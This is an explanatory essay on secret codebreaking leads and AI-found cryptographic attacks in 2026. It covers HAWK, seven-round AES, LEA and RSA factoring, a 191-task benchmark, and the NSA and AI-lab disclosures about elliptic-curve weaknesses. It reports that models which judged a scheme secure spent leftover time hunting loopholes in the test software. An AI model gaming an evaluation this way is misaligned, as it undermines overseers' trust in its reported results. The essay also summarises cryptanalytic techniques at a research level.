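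In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), David Adrian and colleagues offered an explanation for some of the NSA's success that requires no secret mathematics. Millions of servers used the same few 1,024-bit prime numbers for Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Using a published method, an attacker could do one enormous calculation for a given prime, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, and then need little further computation to break each connection that used that prime. Doing this for the most common prime would have exposed about two-thirds of the servers for virtual private networks, which carry organisations' internal traffic over the internet. This explanation would mean that the NSA's advantage over public researchers here was its budget. Leaked descriptions of the agency's system fit this explanation but do not confirm it.

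The documents Snowden leaked contain no evidence that the NSA could break AES or full-size RSA mathematically in 2013. This is only moderate evidence that it couldn't, since the agency might have kept its best results in files he never reached.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

After the reports on Dual_EC, people looked again at other standards that the NSA had influenced. In 2000 NIST had published a set of elliptic curves that became some of the most widely used in the world. The NSA had generated them from unexplained numbers called seeds. If it knew of a rare type of weak curve, it could have tried seeds until one produced such a curve.

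According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best explanation of the seeds had been that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made them by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas had forgotten the exact words, and searchers spent years guessing at them. In October 2026 an Anthropic model found in under half an hour that the seeds had instead come from an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock.

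In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) rewrote the procedure and confirmed the result. For P-256, the most popular curve, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the program accepted the 1,842nd number it tried.

The finding limits how much the NSA could have cheated. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Valsorda generously allowed 16 usable candidates for each second, which gives about a billion possible seeds, or 30 bits of choice. The most specific suspicion, which Bernstein and Lange described in 2017, needed 70 bits. With 30 bits, the NSA could have found a weak curve only if at least one curve in a billion was weak. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had already argued that researchers would probably have noticed a weakness that common.

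The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published. Valsorda could not explain why the rest were missing, although his count allows for the missing seeds. His finding also isn't evidence for or against an attack that works on every elliptic curve, since an agency with such an attack would not care which seed it used.

### How often do others find the same flaw?

Two studies from 2017 measured rediscovery in software, where there are enough cases to count. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, obtained data on more than 200 secret software flaws from a private group that had used them to build attacks between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile. Flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before disclosure. (The two figures come from different calculations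 and do not fit a single constant rate, since 5.7% a year would imply an average life of about 17 years.)

In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the OpenSSL encryption library. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws were discovered independently at least twice within a year.

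Much of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Herr and his colleagues counted duplicate reports of flaws in very popular software, where many people search at once, often for a reward. RAND studied flaws that specialists had selected for attacks, which may be harder to find. Both methods also miss some cases where two people find the same flaw. RAND could not detect a rival who found a flaw and kept quiet, and software makers quickly fixed most of the flaws in Herr's study, leaving little time for anyone else to find them.

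At 5.7% a year, a stockpile of secret flaws would shrink by half in about 12 years, but at 15 to 20% it would take only three or four. The chance that four flaws, the number Stuxnet needed, would all stay secret for a year is 79% at the lower rate and between 41% and 52% at the higher ones. Axelrod and Iliev's browser figures implied a 92% chance.

These rates are hard to apply to mathematics. A programmer can remove a software flaw by accident while rewriting the code, but a flaw in an algorithm remains until people stop using the algorithm. Automatic tools can find many software flaws by feeding a program random input, whereas a new attack on a cipher has usually required a new idea from a much smaller pool of specialists. A single mathematical idea may also break dozens of ciphers.

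Mathematical discoveries also come in clusters. No outsider published differential cryptanalysis for at least fourteen years, and then den Boer, Murphy, and Biham and Shamir all found it or part of it within about two years. Two groups found the same pattern in SHA-0 about a year apart, and two AI companies separately found weaknesses in current cryptography in 2026. Researchers read the same papers and notice the same openings, so the risk that outsiders will rediscover an owner's secret method may stay low for years and then rise sharply, which a steady annual rate doesn't show.

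### The leads nobody knows about

The table includes only leads that ended and that somebody later revealed. Ellis explained that GCHQ normally releases such secrets only after showing that keeping them would bring no further benefit. After Coppersmith's disclosure, Adi Shamir challenged him to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since. Coppersmith chose to remain silent, according to Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*.

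The known cases are also unusual. GCHQ was designing ciphers, IBM and the NSA were strengthening them, and Flame's makers left a forgery behind. None of the cases comes from an agency that secretly read messages and later revealed how, although that kind of lead matters most here.

Known leads in methods of attack shrank from about fifteen years in the 1970s to two to four years after 1990, but part of this decline could be an illusion. Suppose that most secret leads lasted twenty years and a few ended sooner. All the leads that began in the 1970s would be known by now, but a typical lead that began in 2010 would stay hidden until 2030. The only recent leads anyone could list would be the short ones, so leads would seem to be getting shorter even if nothing had changed.

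There are better reasons to think that the leads shrank. Public cryptography grew from a handful of people in the early 1970s to a profession with conferences, journals and competitions. Outsiders discovered linear cryptanalysis and the attack on SHA-1, and there is no sign that the agencies had protected American standards against either. Snowden's documents, which no agency chose to release, show that the NSA in 2013 relied heavily on rigging, theft and large computers. It would have needed these less if it could routinely break good ciphers by mathematics alone.

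The best estimate is therefore that secret codebreakers have had a lead of a few years on new methods of attack since 1990, but there are so few cases that a lead of fifteen years or more remains possible.

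## What can AI do against modern ciphers?

In July 2026 Anthropic published attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. Finding each one took about a week and roughly $100,000 of computing at the company's own prices. The people running the model were not specialists in the schemes it attacked. Until then, original cryptanalysis had come from a small pool of experts, many of them in secret agencies.

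### HAWK's hidden symmetry

HAWK had survived two years of expert review and was the only lattice-based scheme left in NIST's competition for additional post-quantum signatures.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, and HAWK's has hundreds of dimensions. The secret key is a set of arrows that can be combined to reach every point of the grid, and the public key gives their lengths and the angles between them. Suppose the secret arrows in a two-dimensional example are (3, 2) and (4, 3). The public key then consists of their squared lengths, 13 and 25, and the number 3 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 18, which determines the angle between them. An attacker needs to find whole-number arrows that fit those three values, which is easy here because only 3² + 2² makes 13 and there are few ways to make 25. The smallest version, HAWK-256, uses 512 dimensions, and the work of finding short arrows doubles with every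 three or four dimensions searched.

A symmetry shortens a search because part of the answer determines the rest. A six-digit combination has a million possibilities, but only a thousand if it reads the same backwards. In 2025, van Gent and Pulles proved that an unexpected symmetry of HAWK's lattice would let an attacker recover the key from a lattice with half as many dimensions. Nobody knew how to find such a symmetry until Mythos discovered a method, which Straznickas and Weis describe in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*.

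1. *Flip some signs.* HAWK builds its keys from polynomials. Changing the sign of every odd power turns the secret key into a related one. Earlier attacks on this kind of lattice had used a different operation.
2. *Compare the two keys.* The attacker does not know the matrix that turns the first key into the second, but it satisfies simple equations that anyone can write down from the public key. The solutions form a lattice of 256 dimensions, and the wanted matrix is one of its shortest vectors.
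3. *Search the smaller lattice.* This takes searches in 129 dimensions, where the best earlier attack needed 211.
4. *Recover the key.* The matrix reveals the symmetry. The points that the symmetry leaves in place form another lattice of 256 dimensions, and searching that one yields a key that can forge signatures.

The program recovered the keys of two HAWK-256 test cases, each within a few hours on one 96-core server. Anthropic announced that the attack cut the work from 2^64 operations to 2^38. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out that the technical paper instead reports a cut from 2^62 to 2^38 for a single search, or from 2^74 to 2^52 under a more detailed cost model. The attack is millions of times faster by any of these figures.

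HAWK-256 was only a challenge for researchers. For the two sizes meant for use, the attack reduces the work needed from 2^150 to 2^108 and from 2^288 to 2^182, which is still far too much for anyone to carry out. A less rigorous estimate by Straznickas and Weis puts the work at about 2^81 and 2^147. If that is right, the smaller size has little security margin left. Larger keys would restore the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction was that it was compact. The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after the announcement, according to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026). *Beyond LWE* (2026) confirms that the attack does not carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising.

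Mythos worked as a team of agents with access to published papers and mathematical software. One agent rejected the central idea as infeasible, but another made it work. The whole process took about 60 hours. According to Anthropic, the human operator knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice such as how to keep track of ideas.

A second AI-assisted attack on HAWK appeared at almost the same time. An anonymous preprint dated 17 July used different mathematics to reach a weaker result, and the researcher Hengyi Luo later said on NIST's forum that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced it with little guidance. NIST had asked for closer study of exactly this part of HAWK, so both efforts had the same hint. Even so, the timing suggests that such a discovery may be hard to keep secret. The software studies found yearly rediscovery rates of 5.7% to 20%,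 which could be much too low for a scheme that several companies' models are examining at once.

### Seven rounds of AES

AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in ten rounds, and each added round makes attacks much harder. The best attacks take about 2^16 operations against five rounds and 2^40 against six. Before 2026, the best attack against seven rounds took about 2^99.

The seven-round record dated from 2013. In that attack, one guesses nine bytes of the key, enough to undo the outer rounds, and then checks whether the result matches an entry in a huge table of patterns that the four middle rounds can produce. Mythos found a way to recognise a pattern without knowing one of the nine bytes, which cut the number of guesses by a factor of 256, the number of values a byte can take.

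A similar trick works in ordinary arithmetic. For the numbers 2, 5 and 11, the gap between the first and last divided by the gap between the first two is 9 ÷ 3 = 3. Multiplying each number by 4 and adding 7 gives 15, 27 and 51, and the ratio is still 36 ÷ 12 = 3. Someone who did not know the 4 or the 7 could still recognise the original numbers by their ratio. The AES substitution table comes from an algebraic formula, and Mythos used that formula to build a fingerprint that cancels the unknown byte in much the same way, a method it called a Möbius Bridge.

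At first, computing the fingerprint took as much work as it saved. Mythos then found shortcuts that reduced the work for each table entry from about 2^19 table lookups to 2^8.6. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (Nasr and Carlini) puts the final running time between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, 200 to 800 times faster than before.

The attack still needs the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. At a billion messages a second, that would take more than a quadrillion years. Faster computation therefore helps little while the attacker has to wait for the data. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* favors comparing versions of the attack that balance computation and data. On that basis, the improvement is from 2^99 to 2^96.3, or about 6.5 times. Against all ten rounds, the best attack is only about four times faster than trying every key.

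Mythos initially resisted attempting the problem, reporting that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most studied cipher of its kind. A researcher replied that models tend to treat such problems as impossible, and Mythos rewrote the software directing its agents to make them look for new ideas. Over the next three days it received only three substantive prompts, all telling it to keep going and aim higher. The main idea came three days after that. By the end, Mythos had written about a billion tokens, the word fragments that make up a language model's output.

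### LEA and Serpent

Anthropic's largest improvement over published work was against LEA, a cipher for small, low-power devices. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Mythos recovered the key from fewer than 2^30 (about a billion) messages in under an hour on a desktop computer. It also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a finalist in the competition that chose AES. The published attack on 6-round Serpent needed more than 2^70 pairs and 2^90 decryptions.

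Mythos gained less than a factor of ten against the Salsa20 cipher and the Poseidon and SHA-1 hash functions. Anthropic announced these results before releasing the details, so outsiders could not yet test them. The company could check the LEA attack by choosing a random key and confirming that the program recovered it.

Far fewer people have studied LEA than AES, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. If so, the ciphers most at risk from AI are obscure ones, such as national standards and the private designs inside industrial and military equipment. Many of these have survived mainly because few experts have studied them.

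### A test with 191 tasks

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models fail to break cryptographic schemes, which a few successes chosen by a company do not show. It tested models on 191 schemes, most of them entries in four NIST competitions. The team included Anthropic researchers. For each scheme, a model received the source code and could query a separate program that held the secret key. The model had two hours to write an attack, which then had to succeed against new keys without help.

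Practical attacks were already known for 49 of the schemes. Nearly all of the other 142 had no practical attack that the team knew of, so the team also included weakened versions of them, with shorter keys or fewer rounds.

| Model | Known breaks reproduced (of 49) | Other schemes broken in any version (of 142) | Other schemes broken at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 8 |
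| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 12 |
| Claude Mythos 5, with 16 hours | 47 | 75 | 21 |

The last column is less alarming than it looks, because few of the broken schemes had a real design flaw. In the two-hour runs, the five models together broke 14 different schemes at full strength. They exploited a programming error in the sample code for ten of them and a gap in the written specification for two more. Only SpoC and KINDI had a real flaw in their design, and neither became a standard.

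SpoC encrypts messages and protects them against tampering. In one version, the cipher skips its first scrambling step if the message and its accompanying data are both empty. An attacker who obtains two encryptions, one of an empty message and one of a single block, learns the cipher's full internal state after one scrambling step. That step is reversible, so the attacker can run it backwards to recover the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found this attack, using the same two encryptions.

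KINDI is a method for agreeing on keys. Its designers left out a standard check to save time and published a proof that this was safe. The proof assumed that only one encrypted message could produce a given key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered messages could produce the same key, and recovered the secret by watching how the receiver responded to them.

The models may have reproduced some of the breaks from memory, since they had probably read about them. To check this, Fluri and colleagues tested them on AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. An efficient attack that appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended, can recover the secret from 11 outputs. The best models needed 25 and used simpler algebra, and none rediscovered the new method. They could evidently do some original work, though less than the human specialists had.

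When models failed on schemes with known breaks, they had usually found the right flaw but run out of time before producing a working program. With 16 hours instead of two, Mythos 5 succeeded on 57 more tasks, and the shorter run had already found the weakness in about 49 of those. When models judged a full-strength scheme to be secure, most spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the test software.

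Progress between versions was fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of the 49 schemes and Sonnet 5 broke 37. Safeguards in two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, prevented the team from testing them. Those safeguards would also hinder ordinary customers trying to attack a cipher, but they would not stop the companies that make the models or anyone running an open model such as GLM-5.2.

### Factoring RSA numbers

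RSA is secure only while nobody can split its large public number into two primes. The company behind RSA published a list of such numbers as challenges, and several factoring records were set in 2026.

In September Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) number. AI's role is unclear. Lu joked about using pencil and paper, and Scientific American reported that he had seemingly used no AI, although Cognition's own AI agent gave conflicting accounts. A later report by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credited AI agents and graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an RSA key of this size is about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric key.

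Sixteen days after Lu's announcement, Stephen Weis, one of the two researchers behind the HAWK paper, factored an 896-bit number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. Claude's contribution was to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, so roughly 1,100 GPUs were running at once. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) says the GPUs would otherwise have been idle.

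The underlying method is decades old. It looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored. For 55, the number in the toy RSA key, 8² = 64 and 3² = 9 both leave a remainder of 9. So 55 divides 64 − 9 = (8 − 3) × (8 + 3), which gives the factors 5 and 11. For a large number, the best published method, the number field sieve, finds such a pair through an enormous number of small calculations. Most of these are independent of one another, which is why GPUs help so much.

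Websites normally use RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?*, an anonymous monitoring site, estimates that such a key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896, and the standard formula for the sieve's running time gives the same figure. At the speed of Weis's calculation, factoring one would take about a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs. Better software and more chips cannot make up that difference, so an attacker would need a new mathematical idea or a large quantum computer.

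By the same formula, 1,024-bit keys are only about 30 times harder to factor than RSA-896, which suggests some 900 GPU-years, or around $16 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The estimate is rough because the last stage of the calculation needs a great deal of memory and fast connections between machines. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor these keys and to forge signatures made with them. Kovacs (2026) adds in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

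Website operators largely gave up 1,024-bit keys more than ten years ago, but old recordings and old equipment remain. Many websites once used a single RSA key to protect the start of every visit. An eavesdropper who recorded such a site's traffic could now factor one number and read all of it. An attacker could also forge software updates for any old device that still accepts ones signed with a 1,024-bit key.

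### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many other results in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. It held that the work in the hardest cases must grow exponentially, doubling each time n increases by some fixed amount. OpenAI released a refutation with a computer-checked proof on 26 October, and Anthropic posted its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Researchers found simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

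An attacker can rewrite the search for an encryption key as a 3-SAT problem. But the formula has to describe every step of the scrambling, so for AES it would have tens of thousands of variables. Suppose it has 30,000, and that a new algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^√n steps, far fewer than the hypothesis allowed. The attack would take about 2^173 steps, more than the 2^128 needed to try every 128-bit key. The refutation therefore does not break AES, though a much faster algorithm could. One that took 2 to the power of the cube root of n would need only about 2^31 steps, which would take a few seconds.

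RSA has long remained in use despite an algorithm of this general kind. Since the 1980s, the work needed for factoring has grown more slowly than exponentially with key length, and users have responded with longer keys.

The refutation removed support from some theoretical arguments, including several proofs that lattice problems need exponential time, which had assumed the hypothesis. Those proofs dealt with the hardest possible lattices and never guaranteed that the lattices used in encryption were hard. A greater danger would be an algorithm for 3-SAT whose work grew only as a small fixed power of n, which could defeat nearly every cipher except the one-time pad. Whether 3-SAT has an algorithm whose work grows as some fixed power of n, small or large, is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

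### An Enigma message

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke an Enigma message that nobody had read since the war. Its only instruction was to see whether it could break any of the unsolved messages on the website Crypto Cellar Research. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the site's account of what followed.

GPT-6 Astra picked the message it thought most promising and noticed that it might be related to another on the site. From this it guessed a crib, the place name ROSENOW written twice. It then wrote an Enigma simulator and a software version of the bombe. After trying several approaches, it found the key. On 20 September someone used Claude Opus 5 to break a second message, only 63 letters long, with the crib XHARTJENSTEINX, a common signature.

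Cryptanalysts have understood this method since 1940, and a modern computer can search Enigma's rotor settings quickly. The break is therefore weak evidence of AI's ability to attack a modern cipher. It is better evidence of persistence, because GPT-6 Astra chose the target, did the historical research, built the tools and kept going after failed attempts. At Bletchley, several departments had shared that work. An intelligence agency with thousands of old, partly solved messages, such as the Venona traffic, could use that kind of labour even if the model produced no original mathematics.

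### Finding is faster than checking

Mythos took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) puts their effort at several hundred hours, including writing the paper.

Nobody can run an attack that takes 2^89 steps, so Nasr and Carlini tested it in parts. They proved that the fingerprint stays the same whatever the missing byte is, and used the proof-checking program Lean to confirm that wrong guesses would rarely match. They ran the whole attack on a miniature AES, small enough for a computer to try all 17 million keys. They also timed the attack's two basic steps against those of the 2013 version.

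The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because its output was a key that either produced valid signatures or did not. Similarly, one multiplication can check a factorization, and a codebreaker can tell that a decryption worked because the message is readable. Practical attacks, which are the ones a spy wants, therefore largely avoid the bottleneck of checking results.

The delay mainly affects those who must judge a weakness before anyone can exploit it, such as a standards body deciding whether to drop a scheme. After the HAWK announcement, the cryptographer Daniel Apon warned on NIST's forum that AI-generated claims would overwhelm human reviewers. Another cryptographer, Markku-Juhani Saarinen, wanted every such claim to come with a machine-checkable proof or a working attack on a smaller version of the scheme. An agency can face the same problem if it must build a machine costing hundreds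 of millions of dollars before it can try an attack. It would want to be very sure of the mathematics first, and it has fewer people to ask.

### How much margin is left?

Cryptographers disagree about how good AI will become at codebreaking. In October 2026 Matthew Green, of Johns Hopkins University, published a series of posts about the possibility that AI will vastly outperform people at breaking both symmetric and public-key ciphers. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, called the posts rather pessimistic and said he had "stronger faith in the over-engineering cryptographers tend to do". By over-engineering he means the safety margin designers add beyond what known attacks require.

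The published results support Schneier best on symmetric ciphers. Their designers aim for a messy structure that is hard to untangle, and can add rounds without slowing the cipher much. A week of work by Mythos did not bring the seven-round attack on AES close to practical, and the full cipher has three more rounds. LEA's margin is less reassuring. The attack on 13 rounds went from impossible to taking an hour in one step, and although 11 rounds remain, nobody can rule out that the next idea will cover several of them at once. Designers set margins to withstand gradual improvements in known methods, so margins offer less assurance against a new method.

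Green's worry is more justified for public-key cryptography. A public-key system needs a neat mathematical structure to give its owner a shortcut that nobody else can find, and attackers exploit that structure. HAWK lost 42 of its 150 bits of security to a symmetry that its designers and two rounds of reviewers had missed. Mythos found that symmetry mostly by combining published results, and a company can repeat that work cheaply across many schemes.

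Schneier wrote before the December announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies' unpublished findings could show that some margins were too thin, but outsiders cannot yet judge whether they do.

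## What have AI labs found and not published, and who should know?

Outsiders suspected that AI companies were holding back cryptographic results well before any company admitted it. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers written by an unreleased model. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, noticed that cryptography was missing from the list. He was following a post by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, which said that large AI companies had quietly begun testing their internal models against important encryption systems.

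In November Aaronson wrote that the AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", and predicted that some of the algorithms would break "currently deployed cryptosystems". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the alarm that followed came from people misreading this post, which predicted breaks but did not report any.

On 28 November, Cook (2026) gave a reason for doubt in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*: proving a theorem that mathematicians already believe, such as the Riemann hypothesis, would not break a cipher, because an attack needs a new idea. But a model had already produced one for the HAWK attack in July.

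### The lattice papers

The rumours became mixed up with separate work. On 16 November Anthropic privately gave several cryptographers results about lattices, the mathematics behind the main US post-quantum standards. On 26 November *Nature* ran a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. Three days later a post on X led people to the new website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which listed respected cryptographers and promised a statement. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) points out the irony that people took the existence of a group formed to give measured advice as evidence of a catastrophe.

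Even the title of the main paper leaked. Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the title so he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson (2026) describes in *Now It Can Be Told* how Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess titles until one matched the hash.

Anthropic published the papers on 30 November. The attack they describe is theoretical and needs a large quantum computer. The Review Group found that it did not threaten the current standards in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI later said that the weaknesses they were withholding were unrelated to the attack.

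### The official statements

On 2 December the NSA issued a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. According to the statement, AI companies had told the government about findings that weaken "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and these findings "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

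The NSA published a sharper notice the same day. It told the owners and suppliers of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, and warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

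The two agency statements are easier to reconcile if the NSA meant the combined threat from the new discoveries and from quantum computers, since a threat can be significant over several years without being immediate. Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, quotes the passage in a way that supports this reading. Tangermann's headline goes further than the statements, neither of which contains a claim that anyone had broken a protocol. Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*, noted that the NSA had named no companies or algorithms.

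The *Financial Times* identified the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the newspaper, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA had briefed the British centre and that Whitehouse saw no immediate threat.

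Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the story in a joint statement on 5 December. They said they had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". NIST's post-quantum standards use different mathematics and do not have these flaws. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

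### The reported pause

On 6 December two news organisations described what had been happening in private. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking to the government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress. The labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it.

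Reuters reported the same day that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the rules the NSA was considering, as described to Reuters by two people familiar with them.

- Staff doing sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies might need government security clearances.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant codebreaking result.
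- Companies would limit how far their customers could use AI to probe cryptographic algorithms for flaws.

The NSA had shown the companies these proposals. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

A New York Times report on 7 December, again citing unnamed sources, made the most specific claims. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), the newspaper reported that the flaw was in elliptic-curve cryptography, that Anthropic had found it in October, and that OpenAI had largely reproduced the result in November.

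| Question | On the record | From unnamed sources | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | Some in current use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | Elliptic-curve systems | Which curves and key sizes |
| How severe? | Real mathematical weaknesses, but no immediate threat to the public | Enough computing power could plausibly break encryption | What an attack would cost |
| Who found them? | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Anthropic in October, then OpenAI in November | Whether anyone else had already found them |
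| What has the US government done? | Told the public and Britain, and urged replacement | Asked for a pause and drafted rules | Whether it uses the weaknesses itself |

A claim is "on the record" here if a named organisation has made it. Outside researchers have not seen the weaknesses, so they cannot check the claim that the post-quantum standards are unaffected.

If OpenAI had heard nothing of Anthropic's result when it started looking, the two discoveries a month or so apart suggest that other companies with similar models will soon find the same thing. If OpenAI had heard that a weakness existed, its success shows only that a rival can reproduce the result after a hint. That is almost as worrying, because the US government has now given everyone that hint.

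### What the announcement gives away

The British in 1941 found their own break, controlled who knew about it and hid its existence. The American government learned of the 2026 weaknesses from private companies, then announced that they existed and urged everyone to replace the affected systems, leaving only the method secret.

A rival can infer much from the announcement. Moving to post-quantum cryptography replaces public-key systems and leaves ciphers such as AES in place, so the weaknesses are almost certainly in public-key cryptography. The NSA's guidance allows larger RSA keys as a stopgap, which suggests the weaknesses are not in RSA. That is consistent with the New York Times report. A rival also knows that two teams succeeded using the AI models of 2026.

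Knowing that an answer exists makes it worth spending more to find it. Suppose a government could search for weaknesses for $10 million and thought it had a 2% chance of success. It would expect to spend $500 million per success. If the announcement raised its estimate to 50%, that figure would fall to $20 million. These numbers are invented, but a higher chance of success would certainly lower the expected price. Claude Mythos at first resisted attacking AES on the grounds that there was nothing easy to find. An operator can now tell a model that there is something to find elsewhere.

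Those who know the method may still have a large advantage if they can afford the computing. Replacing the encryption takes years and doesn't protect messages already recorded, so the NSA loses less by announcing a weakness than Bletchley would have. The NSA's call for replacement is therefore not evidence that it has decided against using the weaknesses.

It also had less choice than the British. Staff at two companies knew the secret and a third company was making progress in the same field, so the secret had low persistence, in Axelrod and Iliev's terms. An owner who also depends on the weak system has good reason to start repairs before a rival finds the flaw.

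### Exploit, share or publish

A government that learns of a weakness can exploit it, tell the people who can repair it, or publish it. The United States makes this choice through a formal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the competing interests at stake. The White House published the procedure's rules in 2017.

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it. The NSA runs the secretariat.
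2. Other agencies have five working days to say whether the flaw affects their interests and whether they agree.
3. If they disagree and cannot settle it, a board votes. Its members include the departments of Commerce, State and the Treasury as well as the intelligence agencies.
4. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

The board weighs how many people rely on the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much intelligence it would yield and whether a repair is possible. Under the 2017 rules, a weakness in an NSA-approved cryptographic function goes first to the NSA, which then submits it. Critics see a conflict of interest, because the agency that gains most from keeping a flaw also controls its submission. In 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it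 had used them first.

The procedure was designed for software flaws and is poorly suited to mathematical weaknesses. When an agency tells Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, Microsoft can fix it and send customers the fix, often before anyone else knows about the flaw. Nobody can do that for an algorithm that thousands of manufacturers have built into their products. Telling all of them would amount to publishing the weakness, while telling only the largest would leave most users unprotected. The rules also bind agencies, not companies, so Anthropic and OpenAI could lawfully have chosen differently unless another law or a contract prevented them.

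American officials have often justified keeping a flaw secret by arguing that "nobody but us" (NOBUS) could use it. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example in 2013 of a flaw that would take "four acres of Cray computers" to exploit. The attack on shared 1,024-bit primes, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars per prime, roughly fits his description.

The judgement can go wrong in at least two ways. An outsider can take over a back door meant for a single owner, as intruders at Juniper did by replacing one number in Dual_EC, or someone can steal the attack software. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years before its software for doing so, EternalBlue, was stolen and then published in April 2017 by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. Microsoft had issued a fix the month before, apparently after a warning from the NSA. In May, criminals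 or state hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals.

The 2026 weaknesses can hardly pass the NOBUS test, since two companies found them before the NSA, as far as outsiders know. The need for a lot of computing power might stop small criminal groups, but not China, which has large computing clusters of its own.

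### The dispute of the 1970s

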